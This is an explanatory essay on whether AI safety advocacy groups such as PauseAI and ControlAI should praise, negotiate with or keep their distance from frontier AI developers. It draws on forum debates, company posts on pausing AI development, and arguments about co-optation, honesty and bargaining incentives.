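# Should AI safety advocates send cooperative signals to frontier AI developers?

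## What a cooperative signal is and who is arguing about it

AI safety advocates campaign to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Much of their work concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some advocates want stricter laws for these companies, while others want a pause in training more capable models, usually under an international agreement. A cooperative signal is an act or statement that shows a developer that an advocacy group will deal in good faith or reward a concession. Examples include praising a company for a safety measure and promising to call off a protest. Advocates disagree about whether such signals make concessions more likely or just give companies approval they have not earned.

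The disagreement became harder to avoid in 2026, when AI company staff petitioned the US government to help slow the industry, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for slower development. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) covers the petition, and International Business Times UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026) reports Altman and Musk's support.

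Most of what is at issue appears in a short exchange of comments under an essay by Holly Elmore, founder of the protest group PauseAI US, on why she is not nice or cool with people who work at AI companies. One commenter replied that contempt for the other side, even when justified, does not settle how to treat it. If both sides have some power, the commenter argued, they may end up negotiating anyway. Advocates can then serve their own ends by signalling that they will not go back on their word or use the talks as an ambush. A company that expects an ambush has to defend itself, and its defence hurts the advocates too. The commenter was not sure how this applied to PauseAI.

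Someone replied that what the commenter called good faith was really "a promise to like me if I play the game right". They argued that building trust for a negotiation doesn't require reassuring people that they are liked, and that any show of cooperation becomes an excuse to act as though both sides had agreed from the start on the most important point, that they are on good terms.

The commenter and the person who replied disagree less than it seems. The commenter wanted to signal only how a group would behave, and the person who replied does not deny that conduct matters in a negotiation. They disagree about whether people will read more into such a signal. The commenter thinks a group can tell a company "we will keep our word" without implying approval. The person who replied expects people to take the same words as "we approve of you", whatever the group meant. That is a prediction about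 how companies and onlookers behave, so evidence can count for or against it.

### The groups and their demands

PauseAI is an international network of volunteers and local groups. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the organisation reported spending a total of under $600,000 over three years, across more than 15 countries. Its PauseAI (2024) proposal called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI later dropped the GPT-4 threshold. PauseAI US, a separate American nonprofit, asks Congress to support a treaty halting frontier development. It has a staff of three and a projected yearly budget of $440,000, according to Elmore's *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*. (EA is effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with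 limited resources. Elmore was an organiser in it for a decade.)

Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and its members have blockaded company offices. Elmore wrote that she had removed Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to use illegal and disruptive tactics. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* noted that PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

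Several groups that seldom protest want equally drastic measures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, argues for an international agreement to stop work on superintelligence. Aaron Scher, a MIRI researcher, gave part of the reasoning in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. He argued that nobody knows at what point development becomes dangerous, so stopping soon is safer than trying to go right up to that point. ControlAI, a campaign group that began in London, lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposes a more conditional treaty, which would trigger a pause once AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. It first proposed the treaty in *Time* and published a paper on it the next year, announced in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*.

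Other organisations ask for less, or for different things. The AI Futures Project forecasts AI development. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has pressed companies to disclose more about their systems and to protect employees who raise concerns. Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund work on legislation, including California's SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024. METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and they mostly need developers to give them access and the freedom to publish their findings.

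A developer could grant some of these demands immediately, such as letting in evaluators, publishing its safety plans or releasing former staff from gag clauses, but it cannot grant a treaty. PauseAI concedes in its proposal that nobody can expect a company or country to risk its competitive position with a long pause while rivals carry on. Elmore also calls for an international treaty in *Pause World*, though she would count even a bilateral one between the United States and China as an improvement.

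People who worry about AI also disagree about whether a company willing to pause alone should do so. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a discussion thread that Elmore began in 2022, she wrote that the researcher Carl Shulman had told her that the pauses he considered bad were unilateral. She partly disagreed, but PauseAI was not asking for unilateral pauses. A commenter replied by quoting Shulman's view that a voluntary pause now could use up the chance for a more valuable one later.

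Even so, a group that mainly wants governments to act may have reason to bargain with a company. A developer can lobby for or against a treaty. It can also promise to pause if every major rival does the same. Such a promise requires little of the developer when it is made, and others can cite it later. In 2025, Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices to press its chief executive for roughly this kind of promise.

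Campaigners sometimes make both kinds of demand at once. When PauseAI US protested at OpenAI in February 2024, its "small ask" was that the company reverse a change to its usage policy on military work, which OpenAI could have done by editing a web page. Its "big ask", as at every protest, was to pause AI.

The people in this debate don't divide neatly into friends and enemies of the companies. A commenter on Elmore's farewell post to the effective altruism community, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, cited a survey of users of the movement's online forum. It found that 13% wanted artificial general intelligence never to be built, 26% wanted some form of pause now, 21% wanted a pause if a particular event happened or a threshold was reached, and only 5% wanted to speed up. So most of the people Elmore was leaving already favoured stopping under some conditions, and her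 complaint was chiefly about how they treated the companies in the meantime.

### A scale of signals

"Cooperation" covers everything from a handshake to a salary, and people who argue about it often have different points on that range in mind. In rising order of commitment, the main kinds are these:

1. Civility. The group avoids insults and its members will talk to company staff as people. Elmore refuses even this much as a social matter: she wrote that she would not befriend lab employees or attend parties where she had to be nice to them. She did leave them one opening, which was to contact her if they had damaging information to share or needed help leaving.

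2. Credit for a step. The group says in public that a company did something right. The more careful version is conditional credit, which attaches to a specific, checkable step and which the group withholds or withdraws without it. Had OpenAI restored its old usage policy in 2024, PauseAI US could have acknowledged that one change and gone on condemning the rest.

3. Private talks. Representatives meet, explain what they want and find out what the company might accept. The group now has something to lose, because its own supporters cannot see what it is saying. PauseAI US declines to work with the labs.

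4. An offer to end a campaign. The group names a demand and undertakes to stop a particular line of pressure once the company meets it. This is an assurance: a believable promise that pressure will stop, or will not increase, if the other side does what is asked. Bargaining theory gives a formal account of why threats need one.

5. A joint statement or bill. The group puts its name beside the company's on an agreed text. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence warning about extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety had organised, alongside academics with no stake in those companies.

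6. Taking access, money or jobs. The advocate now depends on the developer for something. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, while writing that companies like it had a significant probability of destroying humanity's entire future. Elmore's verdict, which *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* records, was one word: "Sellout".

This order is rough. It mainly reflects how hard each signal is to reverse, and a private conversation that comes to nothing may bind a group less than a public compliment that the company prints in its advertising. An advocate can quickly stop being polite, but someone who resigns from a laboratory gives up an income, colleagues and perhaps the only route to the systems they study. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes the researcher David Krueger on why people are drawn to work at laboratories.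 He says many feel that anyone who wants to work on the best models has to work in industry.

A person's place on the scale does not determine their politics either. Esben Kran, a technical researcher who commented on Elmore's thread, works with the labs when he thinks it improves safety. He also thinks regulation should not be designed to please them, since they are the natural opponents of any regulation in their field. His work with the labs puts him fairly high on the scale, but his view of what the law should require is not far from Elmore's.

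### Tone and terms

Much of the argument confuses tone with terms, which can vary separately. Tone is how a group speaks to and about a company. Terms are what the group demands, what it offers in return and whether it will keep its side of the deal. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *How to Negotiate in Good Faith* defines negotiating in good faith as wanting to reach an agreement and committing to fulfil it, which concerns only terms. A trade union can call the management thieves at the factory gate, sign a contract the same evening and honour it for three years. The volunteers PauseAI US sends to Congress do the reverse, asking for a worldwide halt in courteous meetings with legislators' staff.

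Elmore mostly objects to the tone that others expect of her. In June 2026, she complained in *Real kindness* that people want her to soften the message when she tells AI developers they are part of something terrible, to assure them that it is not their fault, and to congratulate them endlessly if they change. She will not "foot the bill" for those feelings. Days later, in a post on callouts, she wrote that hesitating to correct such people means selling out the whole world for their comfort. A group could accept all of these objections and still tell OpenAI exactly which action would end which protest.

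The 2024 protest shows how an offer's terms can be its weak point. If OpenAI had granted the small ask, the protests would have continued over the big one. Reversing the policy might have brought the company a day's good publicity but no reduction in pressure. A politer leaflet would not have changed that, but a narrower promise might have, such as dropping military work as a protest theme for as long as the old policy stayed in force.

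Accuracy matters along with the terms, because a company has less reason to settle with a group if it thinks the group will misdescribe what the company did. Elmore's press release for the protest had confused OpenAI's usage policy with its charter, its founding statement of principles, and she corrected the error before the event. Mikhail Samin, who attended, argued that even the corrected message misled people, because OpenAI's dealings with the Pentagon at the time consisted of open-source cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing suicide among veterans. Elmore thought the criticism was unclear and, as far as she understood it, wrong.

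The separation has limits. Open contempt is some evidence about whether a group would ever stop, and a company may fairly treat it that way. Tone also reaches people other than the company. When Elmore told the effective altruists that she was "already beating" them in argument, one commenter warned that she was pushing away people who were still making up their minds. Another thought the antagonism attracted disillusioned members whom a new movement could use. Neither had numbers, and both were talking about recruits. A tone that works on recruits could still make a company less willing to talk, or the reverse.

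### Access, pressure and absorption

Advocates call influence through access, expertise and jobs the inside game. One of its successes, according to Transformer, came when safety researchers within the labs persuaded their employers to set aside computing power for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The outside game is influence through public pressure, protest and elections. Trazzi's hunger strike is a small example. He had found a brief PauseAI protest too easy to ignore and concluded that pressuring a company meant coming back every day and being annoying.

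Cooperative signals play a different role in each game. An insider needs the company's goodwill to have any influence at all. An outsider first needs leverage, which is the ability to make refusing a demand worse for the developer than granting it. Elections became a source of leverage in 2026. Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to AI regulation, had launched with more than $100 million, some of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the fund had taken in no new donations in the previous quarter, while funds that back AI safety had become a major force. A developer that expects those funds to help elect tougher legislators has a reason to accept a moderate bill now. Without some such reason to compromise, a developer can ignore a campaign and gains little from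 an offer to end it.

Critics of cooperation worry about what scholars usually call co-optation, in which a movement adopts its target's aims, language or limits while gaining little of what it wanted. Elmore thinks this has already happened to much of effective altruism. She says its members assume that AI safety involves staying on good terms with the labs, and that most of their reasons for dismissing a pause are about protecting their access and reputation. Kokotajlo, looking back on his time at OpenAI, gave her partial support, writing that peer pressure, money and status strongly affect even people who believe they are immune.

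But holding a belief that suits the companies is weak evidence that someone has been absorbed by them. One of Elmore's critics offered a simpler explanation, that people differ in their estimates of how well a pause movement would work, how much safety research can be done inside the labs, and how likely catastrophe is. Someone persuaded by the evidence to work with Anthropic and someone persuaded by the salary would explain themselves the same way, and both might be sincere. A commenter on another of Elmore's posts, *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, suggested that people who take lab jobs anyway could partly guard against absorption by living well below their new salary, keeping friends outside the company, and announcing before they start which acts by their employer would make them leave.

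## The case against cooperative signals

Holly Elmore and the campaign group ControlAI have made most of the case against cooperative signals, though neither has set it all out in one place. The case has five arguments, and an advocate could accept any one and reject the rest.

### Friendliness looks like approval

Elmore worries about what outsiders conclude when activists and company staff get on well. In an interview with The Inside View, *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she said that a protest at a company is easier to understand because people can see who the activists are and whom they oppose. Journalists had cared more about her group's conflict with Meta than about what governments should do. She thought the line between activists and insiders was blurred in AI, and compared them with climate activists and oil executives. If a campaigner says a company may kill everyone and then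 goes to its staff's parties, onlookers may decide that she doesn't mean it. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* argues more harshly that advocates who won't condemn people working in the industry look like hypocrites who don't believe their own warnings.

Elmore thinks friendliness also affects the advocates themselves. "It should hurt to work with AI companies," she wrote in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, adding that people should look for excuses not to do it even when they have an important reason to. She doesn't quite rule out contact here, but she objects that people who feel comfortable with it have stopped noticing that anything is wrong.

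Felix De Simone, organising director at PauseAI US, previously worked in environmental policy. He told Transformer that climate campaigners learned decades ago not to trust industry or let it set the narrative, after companies like Exxon knowingly lied about fossil fuels. He said some people in AI safety still sort AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys", even though all of them are in the same race.

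The comparison is imperfect because Exxon misled the public about a danger, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies signed a public warning about extinction. De Simone could answer that a company can admit a danger and still control how people talk about it, but the climate case isn't evidence for that.

Nobody in this debate has measured how the public interprets civility between advocates and developers. Elmore also sets a demanding standard. In the podcast episode *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she accused the host, Liron Shapira, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, of selling out. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, which wants work on superintelligence stopped, so few outsiders are likely to take him for a supporter of the AI companies, regardless of whom he associates with.

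### Vague statements cost a company nothing

ControlAI objects to giving companies credit for talk. It made this argument in June 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a post that mentioned slowing down.

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro, who leads the company's Anthropic Institute, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Most of the post describes how much of its AI development the company already hands to its model, Claude, which by May was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. Favaro and Clark wrote that if the trend continued, an AI system might design and build its own successor without people, which they called recursive self-improvement. They did not think this inevitable, but thought it might raise the risk of humans losing control.

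They argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. If such verification systems existed, Anthropic expected to slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. They wrote that a company could stop alone immediately, but that this would mainly change which company led. They also promised to organise discussions about coordination and publish the results.

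OpenAI's post, *Built for broad benefit*, followed on 8 June. In it, Altman and Pachocki (2026) proposed an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They did not say who would decide when a slowdown was needed, or what OpenAI would do then. They also listed the company's three main goals, which were an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth, and a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence) for every person in the world.

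Several news outlets reported Anthropic's post as a call to stop. Fortune's headline for Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) described the company as urging "a global pause on development", though the article gave the condition that other developers stop too. CNN's headline for Isidore's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (2026) referred to a "global freeze". Others were more careful. Arab News, in *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026), described a plan for use if risks rose, and Scientific American reported that companies should be ready to slow down. The Decoder, in *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, noted that OpenAI's talk of slowing was hard to reconcile with its goals.

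The day after OpenAI's post, ControlAI published *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, accusing both companies of a deliberate public relations technique. In its account, a company makes vague statements that acknowledge many possible risks and benefits but commit it to nothing specific. The company then shows concern to people who worry about AI, including some of its own employees, and enthusiasm to investors and other optimists. Both groups come away feeling that the company cares about their priorities. ControlAI advised watching actions and unequivocal statements rather than treating deliberately vague statements as wins.

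ControlAI pointed to OpenAI's record on regulation as evidence of a pattern. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulating AI was important. By 2025 OpenAI was warning that regulation would weaken America's edge over China and pushing for federal preemption, a national law that would override state AI rules. In spring 2026 it endorsed state legislation in Illinois, including a bill that would largely shield it from liability.

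ControlAI could have added a stronger example from Anthropic. In February 2026, Nolan recounts, the company dropped its central safety pledge, a promise not to train any model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead wouldn't help anyone. The pledge was much more specific than anything in the June posts, and an advocacy group that had praised it would have praised a promise the company later abandoned. Nolan also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing the week before its post, which made some observers suspect hype.

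#### Checking the quotations

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, objected to how ControlAI had used Clark's CNN interview. ControlAI wrote that when Anderson Cooper asked about the downside, Clark sidestepped loss of control and talked about trust, comparing AI systems to hundreds or thousands of new colleagues arriving in a newsroom. In a longer transcript that one commenter posted, Clark makes that comparison but ends by asking how to keep control over "fleets of scientists" larger and faster than any before.

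Cooper also asked whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow or pause. ControlAI quoted only the start of Clark's reply, that the company would keep building. Clark then said that he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and that at some point the world might want to take its foot off the gas. Isidore quotes both the brake pedal remark and the question about control, which supports the commenter. ControlAI said only that the answer "opened" bluntly, so its quotation was accurate, but omitting the rest misled readers about Clark's position.

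Clark used the same image on the BBC in The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), where he imagined the world one day choosing to pause AI research while it absorbed the changes to society. His consistency does little to answer the two-audience charge, since CNN and the BBC both address the general public. ControlAI's more serious allegation is that Anthropic has pitched recursive self-improvement to investors as its path to a "decisive strategic advantage". ControlAI does not quote from those pitches, which would settle the matter.

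ControlAI quoted both posts correctly on slowing down but was less accurate about self-improvement. It misquoted Altman and Pachocki's "automated AI researcher" as "automated AI scientist", which is a minor error. More importantly, it wrote that OpenAI wanted AIs to automate AI development *fully*. Altman and Pachocki described a system that would "increasingly automate" research while remaining steerable, and they expected AI to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

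ControlAI similarly claimed that Anthropic was "unequivocally" stating that it was pursuing recursive self-improvement. The subtitle of Anthropic's post mentions "our progress toward" it, which sounds like a goal, but Favaro and Clark never state that full self-improvement is the company's goal.

The most important omission is Anthropic's statement that it expects to pause if the other leading developers verifiably do the same. Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for roughly this, so some campaigners would value it. The statement is still weak, because "we expect" is a forecast of the company's own behaviour, and the pause depends on a verification system that nobody has built.

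#### Is wanting the option a real position?

Another commenter defended asking only for the option to pause. Someone who thinks AI will probably go well if developers take precautions can want the ability to stop later as one of those precautions, and still think that stopping now would be a disastrous waste. This position is clear, even if headline writers confuse it with a call for a pause. Campaigners who insist that everyone asking for the option also back an immediate pause will lose allies who could have helped build that option. The commenter conceded that people who expect catastrophe have a reason to insist anyway, because the option may no longer work by the time the danger is obvious.

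ControlAI had treated the companies' soft language as manipulation. One reply was that disagreement about the facts leads to disagreement about policy. An executive who thinks the risk is manageable may say so evasively to a worried audience without deceiving anyone. This is a fair point about motive, but it doesn't make the statements concessions, because a sincere statement that doesn't commit the company to anything gives campaigners no more than an insincere one.

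A different commenter objected that companies already going at full speed shouldn't need to placate people who want speed. That objection is weaker, because investors who read about a possible pause may well want to hear that the company doesn't plan one soon.

ControlAI was right that neither company had called for a pause and that some headlines were wrong. Its charge of deliberate vagueness fits OpenAI's "when needed" better than Anthropic's conditions, which were clear enough for Arab News to report correctly. The headlines are also relevant to Elmore's prediction about friendliness. Within a day, some readers had turned a request for the option to pause into a demand for a freeze, and they might plausibly inflate an advocate's limited praise in the same way.

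ControlAI also forecast that the companies' behaviour would change little. In September, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. It had also met its own target of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. This continued work fits ControlAI's forecast, but it also fits what the companies had said about themselves, as neither had promised to slow down alone.

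ControlAI was less accurate about what they would say next. It expected Amodei, at most, to speak out less against people calling for a pause. Within days, as Good Morning America reported, he published an essay arguing that government should have the power to block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic later circulated its own bill in Congress, and the bill leaked in October. One LessWrong commenter wasn't sure whether the essay was a real change or "safety laundering". By ControlAI's own advice, the answer depends on what Anthropic then did about it. A group following that advice can still give conditional credit once a company takes a step that anyone can check.

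### The decision belongs to lawmakers and the public

Gabriel Alfour, who came up with ControlAI's plan to brief legislators directly, thinks advocates have been trying to win over the wrong people. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), he argued that most lawmakers and members of the public had never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He described four steps: get people's attention, inform them, persuade them, and help them act. ControlAI mostly skips persuasion, which he considers the easiest step because people naturally care about staying alive.

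Alfour cited ControlAI's results in reply to the many policy experts who had told the group that these subjects lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians think they can safely discuss. In little more than a year, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 had supported its campaign. He credited the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk from AI and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

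García Martínez wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that just over a third of the lawmakers she had briefed up to May 2025 were members of the House of Commons. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The Commons has 650 MPs, and a commenter on Alfour's post counted about 35 of them among the 112 supporters. The commenter also found that 33 MPs had signed a motion on AI chatbots, and concluded that getting 35 to sign something critical of AI was not very hard. The head of CeSIA, a French organisation that does similar work, disagreed and called the results impressive.

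The supporters also signed something milder than ControlAI's own demand. They reported that scientists and company heads had called extinction risk a global priority, warned that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asked the UK to keep its promise to bring in binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. They did not ask for a ban. Another commenter argued that informed politicians will sign a vague statement but need real persuasion before they pass a law that stops companies making a lot of money. Alfour answered that he wanted to build a series of public political actions, each harder than the last. So far the hardest step hasn't come, and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* notes that the UK's AI bill has stalled.

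Alfour's figures are good evidence against the experts who said politicians would not listen. They don't show that time spent on companies is wasted, because nobody compared it with time spent on politicians. Some of ControlAI's best material came from people who dealt with the companies. Alfour says the evidence he shares most often is the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which persuades legislators partly because the heads of the companies signed it. The commenter who counted the MPs also found a speech on superintelligence by one of the signatory MPs, Ben Lake, who spent much of it on experiments by Apollo Research. Alfour thinks testing organisations like Apollo distract people from telling lawmakers about the danger.

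He objects to compromising before anyone has heard the uncompromised position. Once all politicians know about the risk, he wrote, advocates may be justified in thinking about "practical compromises". ControlAI has been extending the same approach to the United States, where it reports briefing over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025.

### Friends, careers and funding

Few organisations tried the direct approach earlier, and Alfour blames a set of pressures he calls the Spectre rather than any particular person or group. He noticed that everyone who worries about extinction seems to have something to do other than tell the public. An investor can put money into Anthropic, an engineer can join a company's safety department or an outside testing organisation, and a policy specialist can work at a think tank that rarely mentions extinction to politicians. A philanthropist can fund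 any of these. Each choice is defensible on its own, but Alfour thinks that together they protect friendships with company staff and the status of insiders. Scholars of co-optation have described similar pressures in other movements.

Elmore calls this a "courage problem" and says she sees fear in people's eyes when they consider going against AI companies. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she describes a circular argument in which effective altruists would not come to her protests and then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss her strategy. She also alleges that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy lied to her in 2023 about why it would not explore a pause, and that it was really serving Anthropic's interests, though the post gives no evidence of that motive.

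ControlAI's own history is better evidence that money can shape what advocates say. Alfour wrote that the group began with short campaigns on subjects such as deepfakes and the EU's AI Act "to get things going funding-wise". It turned to a sustained campaign on extinction only after raising money for one. While he was fundraising, people repeatedly asked him why he didn't do something less problematic. If funders could steer ControlAI for a while, they can presumably steer groups that care less about independence.

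The theory is much less useful for explaining why any given person disagrees, because almost any reply fits it. When a commenter told Elmore that her tone was driving away sympathetic readers, she answered that he was threatening to stop caring about the problem because she had made him uncomfortable. Another commenter pointed out that this man had made large personal sacrifices to work on AI risk and had worked on a project in favour of grassroots lobbying of Congress, which made him close to the sort of person PauseAI US might hire.

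The wider community also does not seem uniformly hostile to Elmore. A commenter noted that her posts on AI had averaged a good score on the forum over about two years, and that PauseAI US had ranked very well in the previous year's donation vote. In reply, Elmore made a narrower and more believable claim than she usually does. She said that many of the forum's younger and less involved readers liked the idea of a pause, and that her quarrel was with the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area.

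### Softening a view to keep access is dishonest

Advocates who play down their beliefs to stay welcome at a company also misinform everyone else. In the comments under his post, Alfour argued that people at an AI policy organisation who believe in extinction risk act dishonestly if they don't make that belief abundantly clear. He wrote that if staff at the UK's AI Security Institute mainly care about extinction, its report on AI trends should have mentioned it. He thinks years of such omissions explain why politicians are hearing about the danger only now, when companies are already racing.

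Esben Kran, who sometimes works with the labs, described the same habit in his comment on Elmore's thread. The policy professionals he met were "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause. He doubted that they could stay quiet until they had influence and then speak up, because nobody listens to a person who never expressed an opinion while rising.

This argument doesn't depend on how companies behave. Alfour would object to keeping quiet even if it won concessions, and he told one critic that the point would be lost on anyone who didn't value honesty for its own sake. But the argument applies only to signals that require silence. For example, PauseAI US could have offered OpenAI terms on military work and repeated in the same letter that it wanted frontier development halted.

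Some people also speak softly because they are unsure. One commenter found the arguments for AI catastrophe quite solid, but wondered whether they were mistaken because so many people thought the arguments absurd. They also feared the restrictions on hardware and privacy that a real halt might need. An advocate with such doubts would be less honest if they sounded as certain as Alfour.

Confrontational groups have to meet the same standard. A commenter called ControlAI's old deepfakes campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone and said its full arguments were in a report on the campaign's website. ControlAI's account of Clark's CNN interview is open to a similar complaint because it cuts his answers short.

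## The case for cooperative signals

Few of the people who favour cooperative signals think well of AI companies. Buck Shlegeris (2025), of the research nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* that the companies are full of intelligent, often well-meaning people and are on course to destroy the world through ignorance, greed and "contemptible personal ambition". He still spends much of his working life talking to their staff. He and others on his side defend cooperation by its results. They think hostility makes it harder for campaigners to get what they need, starting with concessions from the companies.

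### Punishing a company for progress

Tyler Johnston, who had campaigned for farms to stop keeping hens in cages, made the argument about concessions in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*. A campaign changes which behaviour is good for a company's reputation, so campaigners have to check that they are discouraging the behaviour they want to stop. His example was a campaign against responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies say what safety measures they will adopt as their models become more capable. The campaign, which a commenter attributed to ControlAI, had begun running adverts that quoted company leaders admitting that AI could go catastrophically wrong.

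Johnston wanted leaders to admit this. If the admission ends up in an advert against the company, the next chief executive has a reason to say nothing. A company also has less reason to publish an imperfect safety policy if publishing brings more criticism than having no policy. And the adverts direct public anger at the companies that talk about the danger rather than those that stay quiet.

He contrasted this with Mercy For Animals, which publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for promising better treatment of its chickens. Johnston doubted that anyone there thought the promise had ended the abuse in Popeyes' supply chain. By praising it, the group showed Popeyes and its competitors that they would be rewarded for moving first. If the group had responded with a bigger demand, Popeyes would have heard "We'll punish you even if you make progress." Bargaining theory implies that a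 company is better off refusing if the pressure will continue either way.

One commenter who largely agreed with Johnston tried to explain the campaign's view. As the commenter described it, the campaign thought the companies were already breaking any possible bargain by scaling up systems they knew might kill everyone, so there was no good behaviour to reward. It also thought the public had a right to know what the companies' leaders believed, and to ask why they were building the technology at all. Johnston didn't object to informing the public, but he did object to using the leaders' words to punish a company for publishing a safety policy.

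Another commenter thought company heads would almost certainly not go quiet, because others would then take over the public discussion. They asked for a historical case of too much pressure doing harm. Johnston described activists who had called cage-free eggs a scam. He said cage-free housing cut hens' hours of suffering by nearly half, and that in his experience the attacks only spread the belief that the reform was meaningless. The commenter withdrew their objection with regard to attacks on small improvements.

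So far, the commenter has been right that criticism does not silence the companies. ControlAI attacked their June 2026 posts, and Amodei still published his essay on government powers days later. Safety policies have not held up as well, but when Anthropic dropped its central pledge, Kaplan blamed competitors rather than critics. Johnston's best evidence therefore comes from farming, where one company can improve conditions without a treaty. His argument applies much better to demands that a developer can meet alone than to a pause.

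### Looking like a bid for power

In July 2024, Richard Ngo, then working at OpenAI, made a broader argument about how outsiders see the movement. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) makes three claims.

The first is that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", by which Ngo meant that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money and seeks influence in governments and companies. It favours people who worry about AI risk when giving out jobs and grants, recruits students, and tries to stop the release of some research and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Ngo accepted that nobody achieves anything without some of this. He thought the community did it more than most advocacy groups because it cares so much about results, feels unusual urgency, and concentrates on elites who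 think alike.

Second, Ngo claimed that the world has strong defences against people who seem to be gathering power. These defences work largely regardless of stated motives, and Ngo considered this sensible because people often invent good reasons for wanting power. His examples were conspiratorial journalism, criticism of billionaire philanthropy, and a movement for faster AI progress that had formed around open-source models.

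Third, he expected strategies that rely on power to become riskier. People who take AI seriously early can make investments that bring them far more power later. But as others realise what control over AI is worth, the struggles over it will attract people who are extremely good at winning them.

Ngo suggested two remedies. Advocates could work on legitimacy, by informing the public or designing ways to stop power from becoming too concentrated. They could also care more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI, since competent people will respond sensibly as the risks become clearer. He later added that advocates should stop thinking it was their job to "ensure" that AI goes well, because that belief leads them to try to control other people. When this backfires, they become more worried and seek more control.

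The cooperation in Ngo's title is mostly with society at large. He did not ask advocates to be warm towards OpenAI, and he described AI companies as strongly power-seeking themselves. ControlAI's briefings for legislators fit his advice about informing people better than a private dinner with a chief executive would. ControlAI's requests to legislators fit less well. In the comments, Ngo said most proposals for AI safety regulation are structurally power-seeking because they would let safety people decide which models are allowed.

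Closeness to companies can even undermine the legitimacy that Ngo wanted advocates to build. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* observed that people worried about AI keep creating AI companies and leading investment in them. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* complained that outsiders take the two chief executives for the movement's spokesmen and conclude that each member is "one of them". Someone replied that they had never heard safety people say that OpenAI and Anthropic should be supercharged. That may be true, but outsiders hear far more from Altman and Amodei than from safety researchers.

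Several readers objected to Ngo's working at OpenAI. At their request, he added a disclosure on LessWrong that he worked there and that the company had not reviewed the post. One reader thought this understated the problem, arguing that OpenAI was trying to acquire more power than any company ever had, and that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was other people trying to stop it. Another said that a tobacco company's employee could still have useful advice for people worried about smoking, provided he said where he worked. Ngo argued in his defence that the public already distrusts companies for seeking power, so he had less need to point it out.

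Ngo's job is a reason to check his argument, but parts of it are hard to check. A critic asked how he knew that the Sierra Club or the Anti-Defamation League was less power-seeking. Ngo had no measurements, so he repeated the three features he had already listed and added a fourth, rapid growth. Another reader pointed to the Gates Foundation, which has a lot of money, lobbies governments and influences technology without provoking a comparable defensive reaction.

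The dispute resumed in May 2026 in the comments on *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, a post in which Abraham Rowe (2026) worried about what money from Anthropic was doing to effective altruism. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that the movement probably had political enemies because of its own earlier power-seeking. He called those enemies bad-faith actors, but thought they must have some reason for singling out effective altruists. He asked why they left AI ethics campaigners alone, and why SB 1047 had caused such a fight when people barely discussed much more burdensome bills.

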